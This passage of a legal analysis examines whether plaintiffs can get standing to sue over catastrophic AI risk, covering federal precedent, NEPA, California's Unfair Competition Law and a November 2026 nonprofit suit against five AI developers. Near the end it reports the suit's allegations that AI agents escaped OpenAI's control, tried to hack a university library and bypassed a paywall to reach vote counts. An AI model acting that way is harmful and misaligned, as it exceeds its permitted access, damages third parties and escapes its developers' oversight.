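The D.C. Circuit soon became warier of statistical injuries. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a consumer group argued that a federal standard for tyre pressure warnings was too weak and would lead to more crashes. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, objected that everybody gets "the same dose" of such a risk, so it is not personal to anyone. He added that the group could not strengthen a remote claim by combining 130,000 of them. Precedent prevented him from rejecting all such claims, so he required both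 a substantial increase in the risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. The group submitted more statistics, but the court dismissed its challenge in 2008. Judge Sentelle warned in a concurrence that if judges kept weighing evidence like this, they would start to look like legislators.

Kavanaugh's test would be hard to meet in a suit against one AI developer, because the resident would have to prove that both the total danger and the amount the developer adds to it are substantial. If five companies are training similar models, the total danger could be substantial while the amount any one of them adds is small.

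Justice Kavanaugh wrote the Supreme Court's 5-4 majority opinion in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. One of those people, Sergio Ramirez, could not get a car loan as a result. The alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in the company's files during the period covered by the suit.

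All 8,185 class members wanted damages, but the Court held that only the 1,853 whose alerts had gotten out had standing. The rest had faced a risk that never came about. Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and has no reason to sue because she arrives safely.

Kavanaugh treated injunctions differently. A person at risk of future harm may ask a court to prevent it, provided that the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". This helps the Nevada resident, who wants an order rather than money. Under *TransUnion*, she could not claim damages merely for having lived through a dangerous training run, but she could ask a judge to stop one. She would still have to show that the danger is imminent, even if she calls it a present exposure. Kavanaugh also left open whether distress at learning of a risk could support a claim for damages. The resident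 may well be distressed, but the Court has held elsewhere that an injunction depends on how real the threat is, whatever the plaintiff fears.

### Who decides how much risk is enough

*Standing and Probabilistic Injury* argues that courts should stop requiring a minimum probability of injury. Article III sets no such minimum, and judges are badly placed to estimate the probability at the start of a case. The probability also depends on how they describe the injury. Suppose that hackers steal a woman's personal data. If her injury is identity theft, its probability might be 5%, but if it is the exposure of her data, the money she spends on protection, or her anxiety, the probability is 100% because it has already happened.

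The article proposes that the law under which a plaintiff sues should usually determine which description counts. Physical injury and financial loss would always qualify, while a bare wish to see the government obey the law never would. For cases in between, legislatures and state courts could decide whether exposure to a risk is a wrong in itself. If the plaintiff plausibly pleads an injury that the law recognises, a judge would use ripeness and the rules on injunctions to deal with doubts about when or whether it will happen. In *Monsanto*, for example, the farmers had standing, but the Supreme Court still threw out the nationwide planting ban they had won.

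The article also reads *Clapper* narrowly, as a case about people who could not find out whether a secret programme had affected them. An AI company's plans are at least partly public, and discovery could reveal more. If judges accepted this reading, *Clapper* would be a weaker precedent against the Nevada resident than it was against Hunt in Judge Otake's ruling. Many lower courts have instead treated *Clapper* as the leading case on future injury.

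Even so, the proposal might not help her much. Negligence law generally requires harm that has already occurred, so a court that used it to define injury could conclude that she has not been injured yet. Contract law gives people at risk more room to sue. In *Cole v. General Motors* (2007), car owners could sue over suspect airbags that had never hurt them, because they said they had paid for a safety feature they did not get. The resident, however, has not bought anything from the company. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* also questions whether calling risk an injury solves the problem, since a judge would then have to decide how much risk is enough.

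### When everyone faces the same risk

Whichever description she chooses, the company will reply that everybody else could say the same. Her best answer is *FEC v. Akins*, in which voters sued for information about the finances of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, that every other voter also lacked. Justice Breyer wrote that when the Court had turned away widely shared harms, the harms had also been abstract, such as harm to the public's interest in seeing the law obeyed. An opinion in *Covington v. Jefferson County*, a 2004 Ninth Circuit case, concludes from *Akins* that abstractness, not "wide dispersal," defeats standing.

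Judge Straub used *Akins* in the same way. The trial judge in *Baur* had worried that if one meat-eater could sue, any citizen could challenge any safety rule, and had suggested that Baur turn to the political process. The Second Circuit answered that a political remedy does not by itself disqualify a shared injury, and that requirements such as causation and ripeness would limit the number of suits.

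*Akins* thus answers the objection that the resident's death would be one of eight billion, but it does not help show that her death is likely. The voters already lacked the information when they sued, and a statute entitled them to it, so the Court did not have to estimate any probability.

If the plaintiff describes her injury as her death, it is plainly personal, but she must show that her death is likely enough. If she instead describes it as the risk of death, the injury may exist as soon as training begins, but Kavanaugh's point about everyone getting the same dose applies again. That point is open to doubt, because each person's risk is a risk of her own death. Justice Scalia, who dissented in *Akins*, agreed that a widely shared injury can be personal if each individual suffers it separately.

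Her prospects also depend on where she sues. The Eighth Circuit rejected the idea that a heightened risk is an injury in *Shain v. Veneman* (2004). The Ninth Circuit, which covers both Nevada and California, was more receptive to it in *Central Delta Water Agency v. United States* (2002), a dispute over salt in river water. Hunt also sued in the Ninth Circuit and still lost. But the *Central Delta* plaintiffs could cite the government's own estimate that its plan would violate the salinity standards, and no AI company has published a forecast that specific about its next model.

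## The view that environmental review laws can open the door

In every argument so far, the Nevada resident has had to show how likely the catastrophe is. Some statutes remove part of that burden. If a law requires the government to study a danger before it acts, and the government acts without the study, she may be able to sue over the missing study. Lawyers call this a procedural injury, the denial of a legally required step that protects a plaintiff's concrete interest. The judge would need to decide only whether an agency should have studied a frontier model's safety, not whether the model is safe.

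### The neighbour of the dam

The U.S. Supreme Court (1992) explained the rule in a footnote to *Lujan*. Suppose a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it licenses a dam, and fails to do so. Someone who lives next to the site can sue, even if they cannot prove that the statement would lead the agency to refuse the licence, and even if the dam will not be finished for many years.

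The plaintiff must still show that a statute required the study, that the agency left it out, and that the requirement protects some concrete interest of his, such as his house. But the court relaxes two of the usual requirements. The harm does not have to be close in time, and he needs to show only some possibility that the study would make the agency reconsider.

The Court contrasted this neighbour with people at the other end of the country, whose houses the dam would not flood, and it put the conservationists in *Lujan* in the second group. The Nevada resident would argue that she is a neighbour, since a catastrophe that kills everyone would reach her house too. But her danger is open to doubt in a way that the flooding of land behind a dam is not. Under the relaxed rule, she does not have to show when the harm will come or that a study would prevent it, but she still has to show that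 the agency's decision puts her in danger.

Courts disagree about how much she must show. In *Florida Audubon Society v. Bentsen* (1996), environmentalists wanted the government to study the effects of a tax credit for an ethanol-based fuel additive. They argued that the credit would lead farmers to grow more corn, which would damage wildlife areas the plaintiffs visited. The full D.C. Circuit required them to show that this was substantially probable, and they could not. The Ninth Circuit has required only a "reasonable probability" that the decision threatens the plaintiff's interest. Even that could be hard for the resident to show, because the causal chain from a federal grant to a rogue model is at least as long as the one from a tax credit to a damaged wildlife area.

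### *Massachusetts v. EPA*

Plaintiffs had their best-known success with this reasoning in a climate change case, *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Private organisations had asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act. The agency refused in 2003, and the organisations challenged the refusal in court, joined by Massachusetts and other states and cities. The EPA argued that global warming harmed so many people that nobody had standing to sue over it, but five U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed.

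Justice Stevens found that Massachusetts had suffered a concrete injury. According to affidavits that the EPA did not contest, the sea had risen by 10 to 20 centimetres over the 20th century and had begun to cover the state's coastal land. Massachusetts owned a substantial part of the shore, including about 53 parks, beaches, reservations and sanctuaries, so it had its own loss even if many other places were flooding too.

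The EPA also argued that American cars contributed too little to matter, and that emissions from China and India would cancel out any reduction. Stevens answered that American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and that a cut at home would slow the global increase whatever other countries did. He concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real".

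Judge Otake ruled against Hunt partly because OpenAI's rivals could carry on without it, so an AI plaintiff would want to use the reply about China and India. That reply fits AI less well. Each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided reduces warming a little, but if one company stops training and a rival builds a similar model six months later, the resident may have gained only a six-month delay. Massachusetts also faced an opponent that accepted the link between emissions and warming, whereas an AI company would dispute that its next model adds to catastrophic risks, even if it warns its investors about them.

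Massachusetts also had the procedural right that Hunt lacked, because Congress had authorised challenges to the EPA's refusals. This was a right to challenge an agency's decision in court, not a right to a study like the neighbour's in the dam example. *Reconciling Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, observes that the Court modified *Lujan*'s approach without explaining how the change fits its logic.

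Massachusetts's status as a state also mattered. Stevens wrote that a state gives up certain powers when it joins the Union, so Massachusetts cannot negotiate a climate treaty with China or invade Rhode Island to force it to cut emissions. He held that Massachusetts was therefore entitled to "special solicitude" when a court considered its standing. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with three colleagues, accused the majority of devising a new doctrine.

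The Court has since retreated from the doctrine of special solicitude for states without overruling it. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that Texas and Louisiana could not challenge the federal government's priorities for immigration arrests. Justice Gorsuch, joined by two other justices, noted that the majority had not mentioned special solicitude and suggested that lower courts leave the idea "on the shelf". A state that sued a federal agency over AI could not count on favourable treatment. It would also lack a statute like the Clean Air Act, which ordered the EPA to regulate pollutants it judged dangerous, because Congress has given no agency a similar order about frontier models.

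### The limit in *Summers*

In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court set a firm limit on lawsuits over lost procedural rights. The Forest Service had exempted small timber-salvage projects from its usual rules on public notice, comment and appeal. Environmental groups challenged the exemption, along with the sale of timber from 238 fire-damaged acres. They settled the dispute over the timber but continued to challenge the exemption, arguing that they would lose the chance to comment on later projects. The Court held, by five votes to four, that losing a procedural right did not give them standing unless the loss affected a concrete interest of theirs.

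Dissenting in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, Justice Breyer would have asked whether some members faced a realistic threat of harm, even if nobody could say when or where. An Environmental Law Reporter article named after the case suggests that the majority arguably made procedural suits harder to bring than *Lujan*'s footnote had. If Congress gave every American a right to comment on AI safety plans, someone denied that right would still have to show what other harm she faced.

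### What triggers a federal study

The impact statement in the dam example comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. An agency often begins with a short environmental assessment, and if it expects significant effects, it must write a full impact statement. NEPA does not give anyone a right to sue, so plaintiffs rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law for challenging federal agencies.

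A plaintiff first needs a major federal action. An agency may take one by building, funding or licensing a project. Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to exclude private projects with little or no federal funding, as well as those in which an agency has little involvement and cannot control the outcome.

She also needs an effect on the physical environment. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, local people opposed the restart of its undamaged reactor. They argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to study the psychological harm of living in fear of another accident. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because "a risk of an accident is not an effect on the physical environment". The argument that risk is already an injury is therefore weak under NEPA. But the Court distinguished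 the fear of an accident from the damage an accident would do, which the Commission had studied. An agency could likewise ignore the resident's fear of AI and still have to consider what a catastrophe would do to the physical environment.

### Bacteria, viruses and terrorists

Opponents of several new technologies, including particle colliders and space probes, have sued under NEPA. Some of the early suits succeeded. In 1983, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved an experiment in which University of California scientists would spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order against the experiment because NIH had not seriously considered whether the bacteria would spread, but it struck down a broader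 ban on approving other such releases. The scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, after further review.

NIH also paid much of the cost of a Boston University laboratory in a crowded part of the city for research on Ebola and other deadly germs. Residents sued under both federal and state law. In 2007, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the state should not have accepted an environmental report that did not analyse the worst-case release of a contagious germ. NIH produced a much longer risk assessment in 2012, and a federal judge accepted it the next year. The laboratory began its most dangerous work in 2018, about ten years after the building was finished.

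*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) is more useful for AI because it dealt with the risk of a deliberate attack whose probability nobody could calculate. A power company wanted to store used nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review, partly because it thought the risk too remote and impossible to quantify. The Ninth Circuit held that the Commission could not rule the subject out on those grounds. The Commission then studied an attack, found no significant environmental impact, and won when the same court reviewed its work in 2011. The Third Circuit had meanwhile refused to require such studies.

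Neighbours of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used the Ninth Circuit's ruling to make the Energy Department consider the risk of an attack on a biological laboratory planned there. The department did so, kept its plan and won in court in 2012. The plaintiffs in these cases could make an agency seriously consider an unlikely disaster, but the agency could still disagree with them.

### The Supreme Court narrows NEPA

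Even that has become harder. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed a federal agency's approval of an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The agency had written an impact statement of about 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit faulted the agency for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

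The Supreme Court reversed, with no justice dissenting. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges must give agencies substantial deference over what to study, and that an agency need not examine the effects of other projects separate in time or place. He added that a flaw in a study doesn't necessarily require a judge to cancel the project, at least without reason to think that a better study might change the agency's mind. This makes the relaxed standing rule less valuable, because a plaintiff who can sue without proving that the study would alter the decision may still need something close to that proof to win a useful order.

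In 2025, the White House Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew the NEPA regulations that every federal agency had used for decades. NEPA remains in force, but agencies now follow their own procedures, so a plaintiff has to find out what each one requires.

### Looking for a federal action in AI

A private company does not need a federal permit to train a model. The simplest NEPA claim therefore fails, because no agency makes a decision whose effects it could be required to study. The resident has to look for some other government involvement.

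Federal funding triggered environmental review in *Heckler* because the university needed NIH's approval as a condition of taking research money. Frontier developers, however, mostly fund training with private capital. A small grant would probably fall under the 2023 exclusion, and a July 2025 executive order on data centres goes further by directing agencies to presume that they lack substantial control over a project if federal assistance covers less than half of its cost. The presumption might not bind a court, but it makes agencies less likely to start a review.

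The national laboratories offer a better chance. The Energy Department runs them and has offered federal land for AI data centres, including land at some of the laboratories. A lease can be a federal action, and a data centre affects air, water and electricity supplies. A neighbour could use that harm to establish standing and then challenge other parts of the environmental study. The D.C. Circuit allowed this in *WildEarth Guardians v. Jewell* (2013), where local pollution from coal mining gave environmentalists standing to challenge the government's analysis of climate change. They lost on the merits, but they did not need to prove that climate change would injure them.

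*Seven County* would probably stop most versions of this suit. The agency could argue that it had only approved a building and that another party would decide what to train inside it, just as other companies in that case would decide where to drill for oil. This argument would be weaker if the Energy Department trained the model itself.

Government deployment is also a federal action. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has helped launch missiles in the conflict with Iran. But buying software does not by itself change the physical environment, so a plaintiff would have to show how using the software could do so. Military secrecy is another obstacle. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish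 a study of storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii, because it could not reveal whether it planned to store any there.

The California Environmental Quality Act covers private projects that need discretionary approval from a state or local agency. It is tougher than NEPA because the agency must adopt feasible ways to reduce serious environmental harm or explain why the project's benefits outweigh the remaining harm. A plaintiff can also sue in state court, where Article III does not apply. A new data centre may well need such approval, but a training run does not, so for now the resident could use the law to challenge the building but not the model.

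### The fight over xAI's turbines

Some environmental statutes let private people enforce the law against a company. In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, brought one of these citizen suits against xAI under the Clean Air Act. The NAACP says xAI needed air permits for the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its Colossus 2 data centre. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Earthjustice write in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The case began with 27 turbines, and Mississippi Today reported 69 in October.

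The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the turbines until xAI has permits. Someone who lived nearby and feared human extinction from AI could bring the same suit, because the pollution would give her standing whatever her other reasons for suing. The suit might slow xAI down, but the company could restart the turbines once it had permits, and the permit process would not assess whether Grok was safe.

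In June, the government asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it permanently, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* shows. It argued that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). It also argued that the executive power, which Article II of the Constitution gives to the President, includes a right to end a private suit that enforces federal law.

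On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to dismiss it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the government end a citizen suit on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*. On 30 October, she rejected xAI's own motion, which argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that the Act's citizen suits were unconstitutional. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) quotes her reasoning that people who sue in their own name over harm to themselves do not exercise the government's executive power. A month later, the government was seeking permission to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

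Opponents of citizen suits hope to bring the issue to the Supreme Court. It had not reached the justices by August, when Phillis (2026), in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, counted four pending federal cases. In one, an environmental group accuses Springfield, Tennessee, of letting sewage into a creek. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning group, represents the town. Sean Radomski, one of the town's lawyers, objects to suits in which private people collect fines for the US Treasury, but he would leave many procedural challenges alone, so NEPA cases might survive a ruling in his favour. The Justice Department's theory could spread further, to antitrust and civil rights laws, according to E&E News' *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases*.

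Existing precedent favours the citizens. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a "reasonable concern" about pollution could give environmentalists standing, as E&E News' *Greens to high court* recounts. It also held that fines could redress their injury even though the government kept the money. ExxonMobil asked the Court to overrule the holding on fines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *ExxonMobil v. Environment Texas Citizen Lobby* (2025), but the justices declined to hear its case in June 2025. However, David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Phillis that a challenge he would once have given almost no chance was now "not implausible".

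### AI safety laws and the right to sue

The new state laws on frontier AI have no equivalent to the Clean Air Act's citizen suit, which lets members of the public sue violators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Only the state attorney general can sue for its penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. The law also lets employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

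New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also leaves enforcement to the attorney general and creates no private right to sue. Illinois's SB 315 would help the resident only if it let private people sue. Illinois courts sometimes infer a right to sue that a statute does not state, but only if the statute would otherwise lack an adequate remedy. That is usually hard to show when a public official enforces the statute.

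### What a statute would need to contain

Congress could change this, but it could not simply let everybody sue. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Lujan* that Congress may define new injuries and "articulate chains of causation" that allow a case where none existed before. Congress must at least identify the injury and connect it to the people who may sue. The Endangered Species Act failed that test because Congress did not explain how a violation would injure the people it allowed to sue. Five justices adopted Kennedy's words in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

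A workable AI statute might require an independent safety test before a company trains a model above a certain size. Congress would state in the statute that the test protects people from death or injury if the model escapes control, and would let people at risk sue a company that skipped it. Congress would struggle to define that group when the danger covers everybody, but it could start with people with a more specific stake, such as patients in hospitals that a model could disrupt. Courts would still check that the danger was real, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that Congress cannot turn a harmless violation into an injury by calling it one.

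A right to information, like the voters' right in *FEC v. Akins*, might be easier to defend. If Congress required AI companies to publish their safety tests and let readers sue over missing results, the resident could sue without estimating the chance of extinction. This is less certain after *TransUnion*, where the Court doubted claims over missing information that had caused no further harm.

*Lujan* also mentions that Congress can give a private person a concrete interest in a suit brought for the government's benefit by offering her a cash bounty if she wins. A bounty might solve the standing problem, but it would face the same Article II objection that the government has raised for xAI.

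### What a win delivers

A plaintiff who wins under NEPA gets an environmental study. The Supreme Court explained in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the law forbids "uninformed" agency action but not "unwise" action. An agency can therefore conclude that a project is dangerous and approve it anyway. After the alfalfa farmers in *Monsanto* won under NEPA, the Agriculture Department wrote its impact statement, and in January 2011 it again lifted the restrictions on the engineered crop.

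Massachusetts won a stronger remedy, an order requiring the EPA to reconsider its refusal using only grounds the Clean Air Act allowed. In 2009, the agency found that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and it then regulated emissions from cars. It withdrew that finding in February 2026.

Delay can be very useful even when the study changes nothing. The Boston residents helped delay the laboratory's most dangerous research for years, and a pause of a few months could cover the whole period between planning an AI model and finishing it. But a judge creates that pause by suspending a government approval, and a company doesn't need one to train its own model. Even if the resident found an approval to challenge, the agency that wanted to grant it would also write the study.

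## The view that state courts can hear what federal courts cannot

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that the standing rules that block the Nevada resident in federal court do not bind state courts, even when those courts decide questions of federal law. Lawyers who favour this route file a suit over catastrophic AI risk in state court, and can accept that *Lujan* and *Clapper* keep it out of federal court.

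### Different states, different tests

Some states would give the resident little help. Texas courts model their standing test on the federal one. In land use cases, New York's highest court has required plaintiffs to show a harm that differs in some way from the public's. Someone who fears extinction would struggle to meet that requirement, because extinction would harm everyone.

Other states have looser standing rules. Michigan's Supreme Court adopted the *Lujan* test in 2001 and abandoned it in 2010. Hawaii's Supreme Court held in 2019 that standing does not limit a court's jurisdiction. In 2021, North Carolina's Supreme Court let a politician's campaign committee sue over a television advertisement that lacked a required disclosure, even though he had won the election. A statute gave candidates the right to sue, and the court held that the state constitution did not also require an injury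 in fact.

Under a rule like North Carolina's, a state legislature could let any resident sue an AI developer that skipped a safety test, but it would have to pass a statute first. After *TransUnion*, Congress probably could not let every resident bring the same suit in federal court.

California's constitution has no "case or controversy" requirement. The state sets many of its standing rules statute by statute, and the nonprofits that sued in November 2026 brought their case under one of the broadest.

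### Unlawful or unfair

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. A judge decides the case without a jury, and a private plaintiff can win an injunction or get money back, but not damages. An injunction suits a plaintiff who wants to prevent a catastrophe, and the UCL lets a court issue one against a person who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a judge can act before a company carries out its plan.

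Under the "unlawful" part of the UCL, a plaintiff can sue over a violation of another law, often even if that law does not let private people sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed a UCL claim based on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it.

A nonprofit might try the same thing with SB 53, California's frontier AI law. It could argue that the attorney general's sole power to seek penalties does not stop a private group from seeking an injunction. The company would reply that the legislature chose a single enforcer on purpose. Even if the nonprofit won that argument, the judge might order the company only to publish its safety plan, not to stop a training run.

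The "unfair" part reaches practices that no specific law forbids. California's appeal courts have used at least three tests for it in cases brought by consumers:

- Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness.
- Some require the plaintiff to point to a public policy found in a particular constitutional provision, statute or regulation.
- Some ask whether the injury is substantial, whether benefits outweigh it, and whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it.

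The third test appeals to the Nevada resident because she can cancel a chatbot subscription but cannot opt out of an AI catastrophe. The first and third tests would make a judge weigh a disputed chance of disaster against the benefits of a new model, while the second gives the judge something more familiar to work with.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone, including the Nevada resident, could bring a UCL suit on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by suing large numbers of small businesses, such as car repair shops, over trivial violations and demanding settlements. In November 2004, California's voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. The loss can be tiny, but it must be economic, so fear of extinction does not qualify.

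In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court approved another way for an organisation to meet this test. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of discouraging its doctors from referring patients to providers outside its network, and it threatened to end some doctors' contracts. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, believed the policy was illegal and interfered with their medical judgement. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and trying to persuade Aetna to change it.

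The association could not rely on its members' losses, because the court had ruled in 2009 that the UCL requires the organisation itself to have lost something. Aetna argued that the association had lost nothing, since it would have paid the same salaries anyway. The court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that staff time is worth money and that the association could have spent those hours on other work for its members.

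The court required that an organisation already have a genuine mission that the practice threatens, and that it spend the resources responding to that threat. The organisation cannot count the cost of the lawsuit or of preparing for it. The court reversed a judgment for Aetna but did not decide whether Aetna's policy was unlawful.

California's Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a plaintiff with a loss of her own can ask for an order that mainly protects other people. A nonprofit could therefore sue over a few hundred diverted staff hours and ask the judge to prevent a disaster. It would not have to prove at the outset that the disaster was likely to kill anyone in particular, but it would need persuasive evidence of danger to win.

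### The suit against five AI developers

The four nonprofits filed their suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. They are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents them. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, and the OpenAI and SpaceX entities that develop AI.

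Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Two are attempts to build systems that improve themselves and systems that match or exceed human intelligence. The other three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control.

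The complaint also accuses the companies of violating three California policies, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. The policies are that developers should build frontier AI safely, businesses should not create a public nuisance, and computer systems should be protected from unauthorised access. This accusation looks designed to satisfy judges who require an unfairness claim to rest on an existing law. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nuisance theory covers past incidents as well as future harm.

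The computer access policy fits the past incidents best. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that, besides the July escape from OpenAI, AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They say that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. The news reports they cite link the New Mexico incident to OpenAI and the Georgia one to Anthropic's Claude.

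The companies could answer that nobody told the agents to do any of this, and computer crime laws generally punish people who act knowingly. Athrappully reports that the complaint cites a California law that prevents a developer from defending itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That addresses part of the companies' answer, but the law leaves other defences open, including arguments about causation. It also does not make developing a more capable model a break-in if the model has not yet broken into anything.

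Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own leaders to connect a bypassed paywall to human extinction. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's remark that AI could cause "civilization destruction". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper that considered human-level AI plausible by 2030 and warned that it could "permanently destroy humanity", and a milder comment by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about keeping humanity in control of superintelligence.

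These quotations are useful because a court will usually admit a party's own statements as evidence against it. But they vary a lot in strength. Altman was speaking before he ran OpenAI, and "really, really badly" could describe outcomes well short of extinction. Google can object that Musk does not speak for it.

The groups plead the kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted from the doctors. They claim that they had to take resources from other planned work to deal with harms threatened by each company's models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) names Irreplaceable as a group that shifted resources in this way. The reference to each company matters because a group that spent all its time on OpenAI would struggle to show that Meta had caused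 it any loss.

The nonprofits want two court orders. According to EconoTimes, the first would bar each developer from building or deploying systems more capable than its best system on the day of filing, and the second would stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* likewise describes a ban on AI programs that keep improving themselves without human oversight. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because the suit targets future models.

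Read literally, the first order would freeze each company at its own level, so a company that was behind could not catch up even by building something its rivals already sell. The order Hunt sought would have left OpenAI's competitors free to carry on, which hurt Hunt's case. The nonprofits partly avoid this problem by suing five developers together, but developers outside the suit, including those in China, could still carry on.

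Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Hindustan Times. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, Bot Mutiny reported. CBS News reports that three of the executives, Altman, Amodei and Musk, publicly supported an industry-wide slowdown in October. In an August post that Athrappully quotes, Zuckerberg objected to the argument that AI can be safe only if very few people control it.

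Executives who want a slowdown may not want a judge to impose one, but a court order might be legally safer for them than an agreement among themselves. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### Did the nonprofits injure themselves?

The companies will probably first challenge the claim that diverting resources is an injury. They would argue that a group chooses to spend money campaigning against AI, and that if this counts as a loss, any group could get into court by spending money. Federal judges would be receptive to this argument, because in *Clapper* the Supreme Court rejected standing based on precautions against an uncertain harm, and in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* it rejected standing based on the cost of advocacy.

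The nonprofits can reply that California's Supreme Court has already considered this objection. The court's conditions exclude groups set up in order to sue and spending on the suit itself. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative can point to missions wider than AI and to other work that suffered. The Alliance for Secure AI may have a harder time because it exists to respond to dangerous AI, so it would have to identify some other project it dropped. The case could continue if even one of the four had standing.

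Proposition 64 itself poses a more serious difficulty, because in it the voters declared their intent to stop suits by lawyers whose clients had no injury under the standing requirements of the U.S. Constitution. California's Supreme Court relied partly on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) when it ruled for the doctors. In *Havens*, the U.S. Supreme Court let a fair housing group sue over a landlord's racial discrimination because the discrimination had impaired the group's counselling service. Eleven months after the California ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court called *Havens* an unusual case and read it narrowly in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*.

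The companies can therefore argue that Proposition 64 imported the federal rule, and that the federal rule now excludes the nonprofits. A San Francisco trial judge would still have to follow the ruling for the doctors, since only California's Supreme Court can overrule it. But the companies could try to distinguish that ruling, because Aetna's policy was already in force and affecting doctors when the association's staff began working on it, while the nonprofits want to stop models that do not exist. The nonprofits would answer that the practice they are challenging is the race to build uncontrollable systems, which is under way and has already taken up their staff's time.

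### Removal to federal court

A defendant in a state court can sometimes move the case to federal court, a step called removal. The defendant doesn't need permission, but it generally must file a notice within 30 days of formally receiving the complaint. The state judge must then stop work on the case unless a federal judge sends it back, or "remands" it.

To move a case from state to federal court, the company needs a ground for federal jurisdiction. It normally cannot rely on the parties being from different states if any defendant is sued in its home state, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. Some federal courts let companies avoid this restriction by moving the case before the plaintiff has served the local defendant. Even then, every plaintiff must be from a different state than every defendant.

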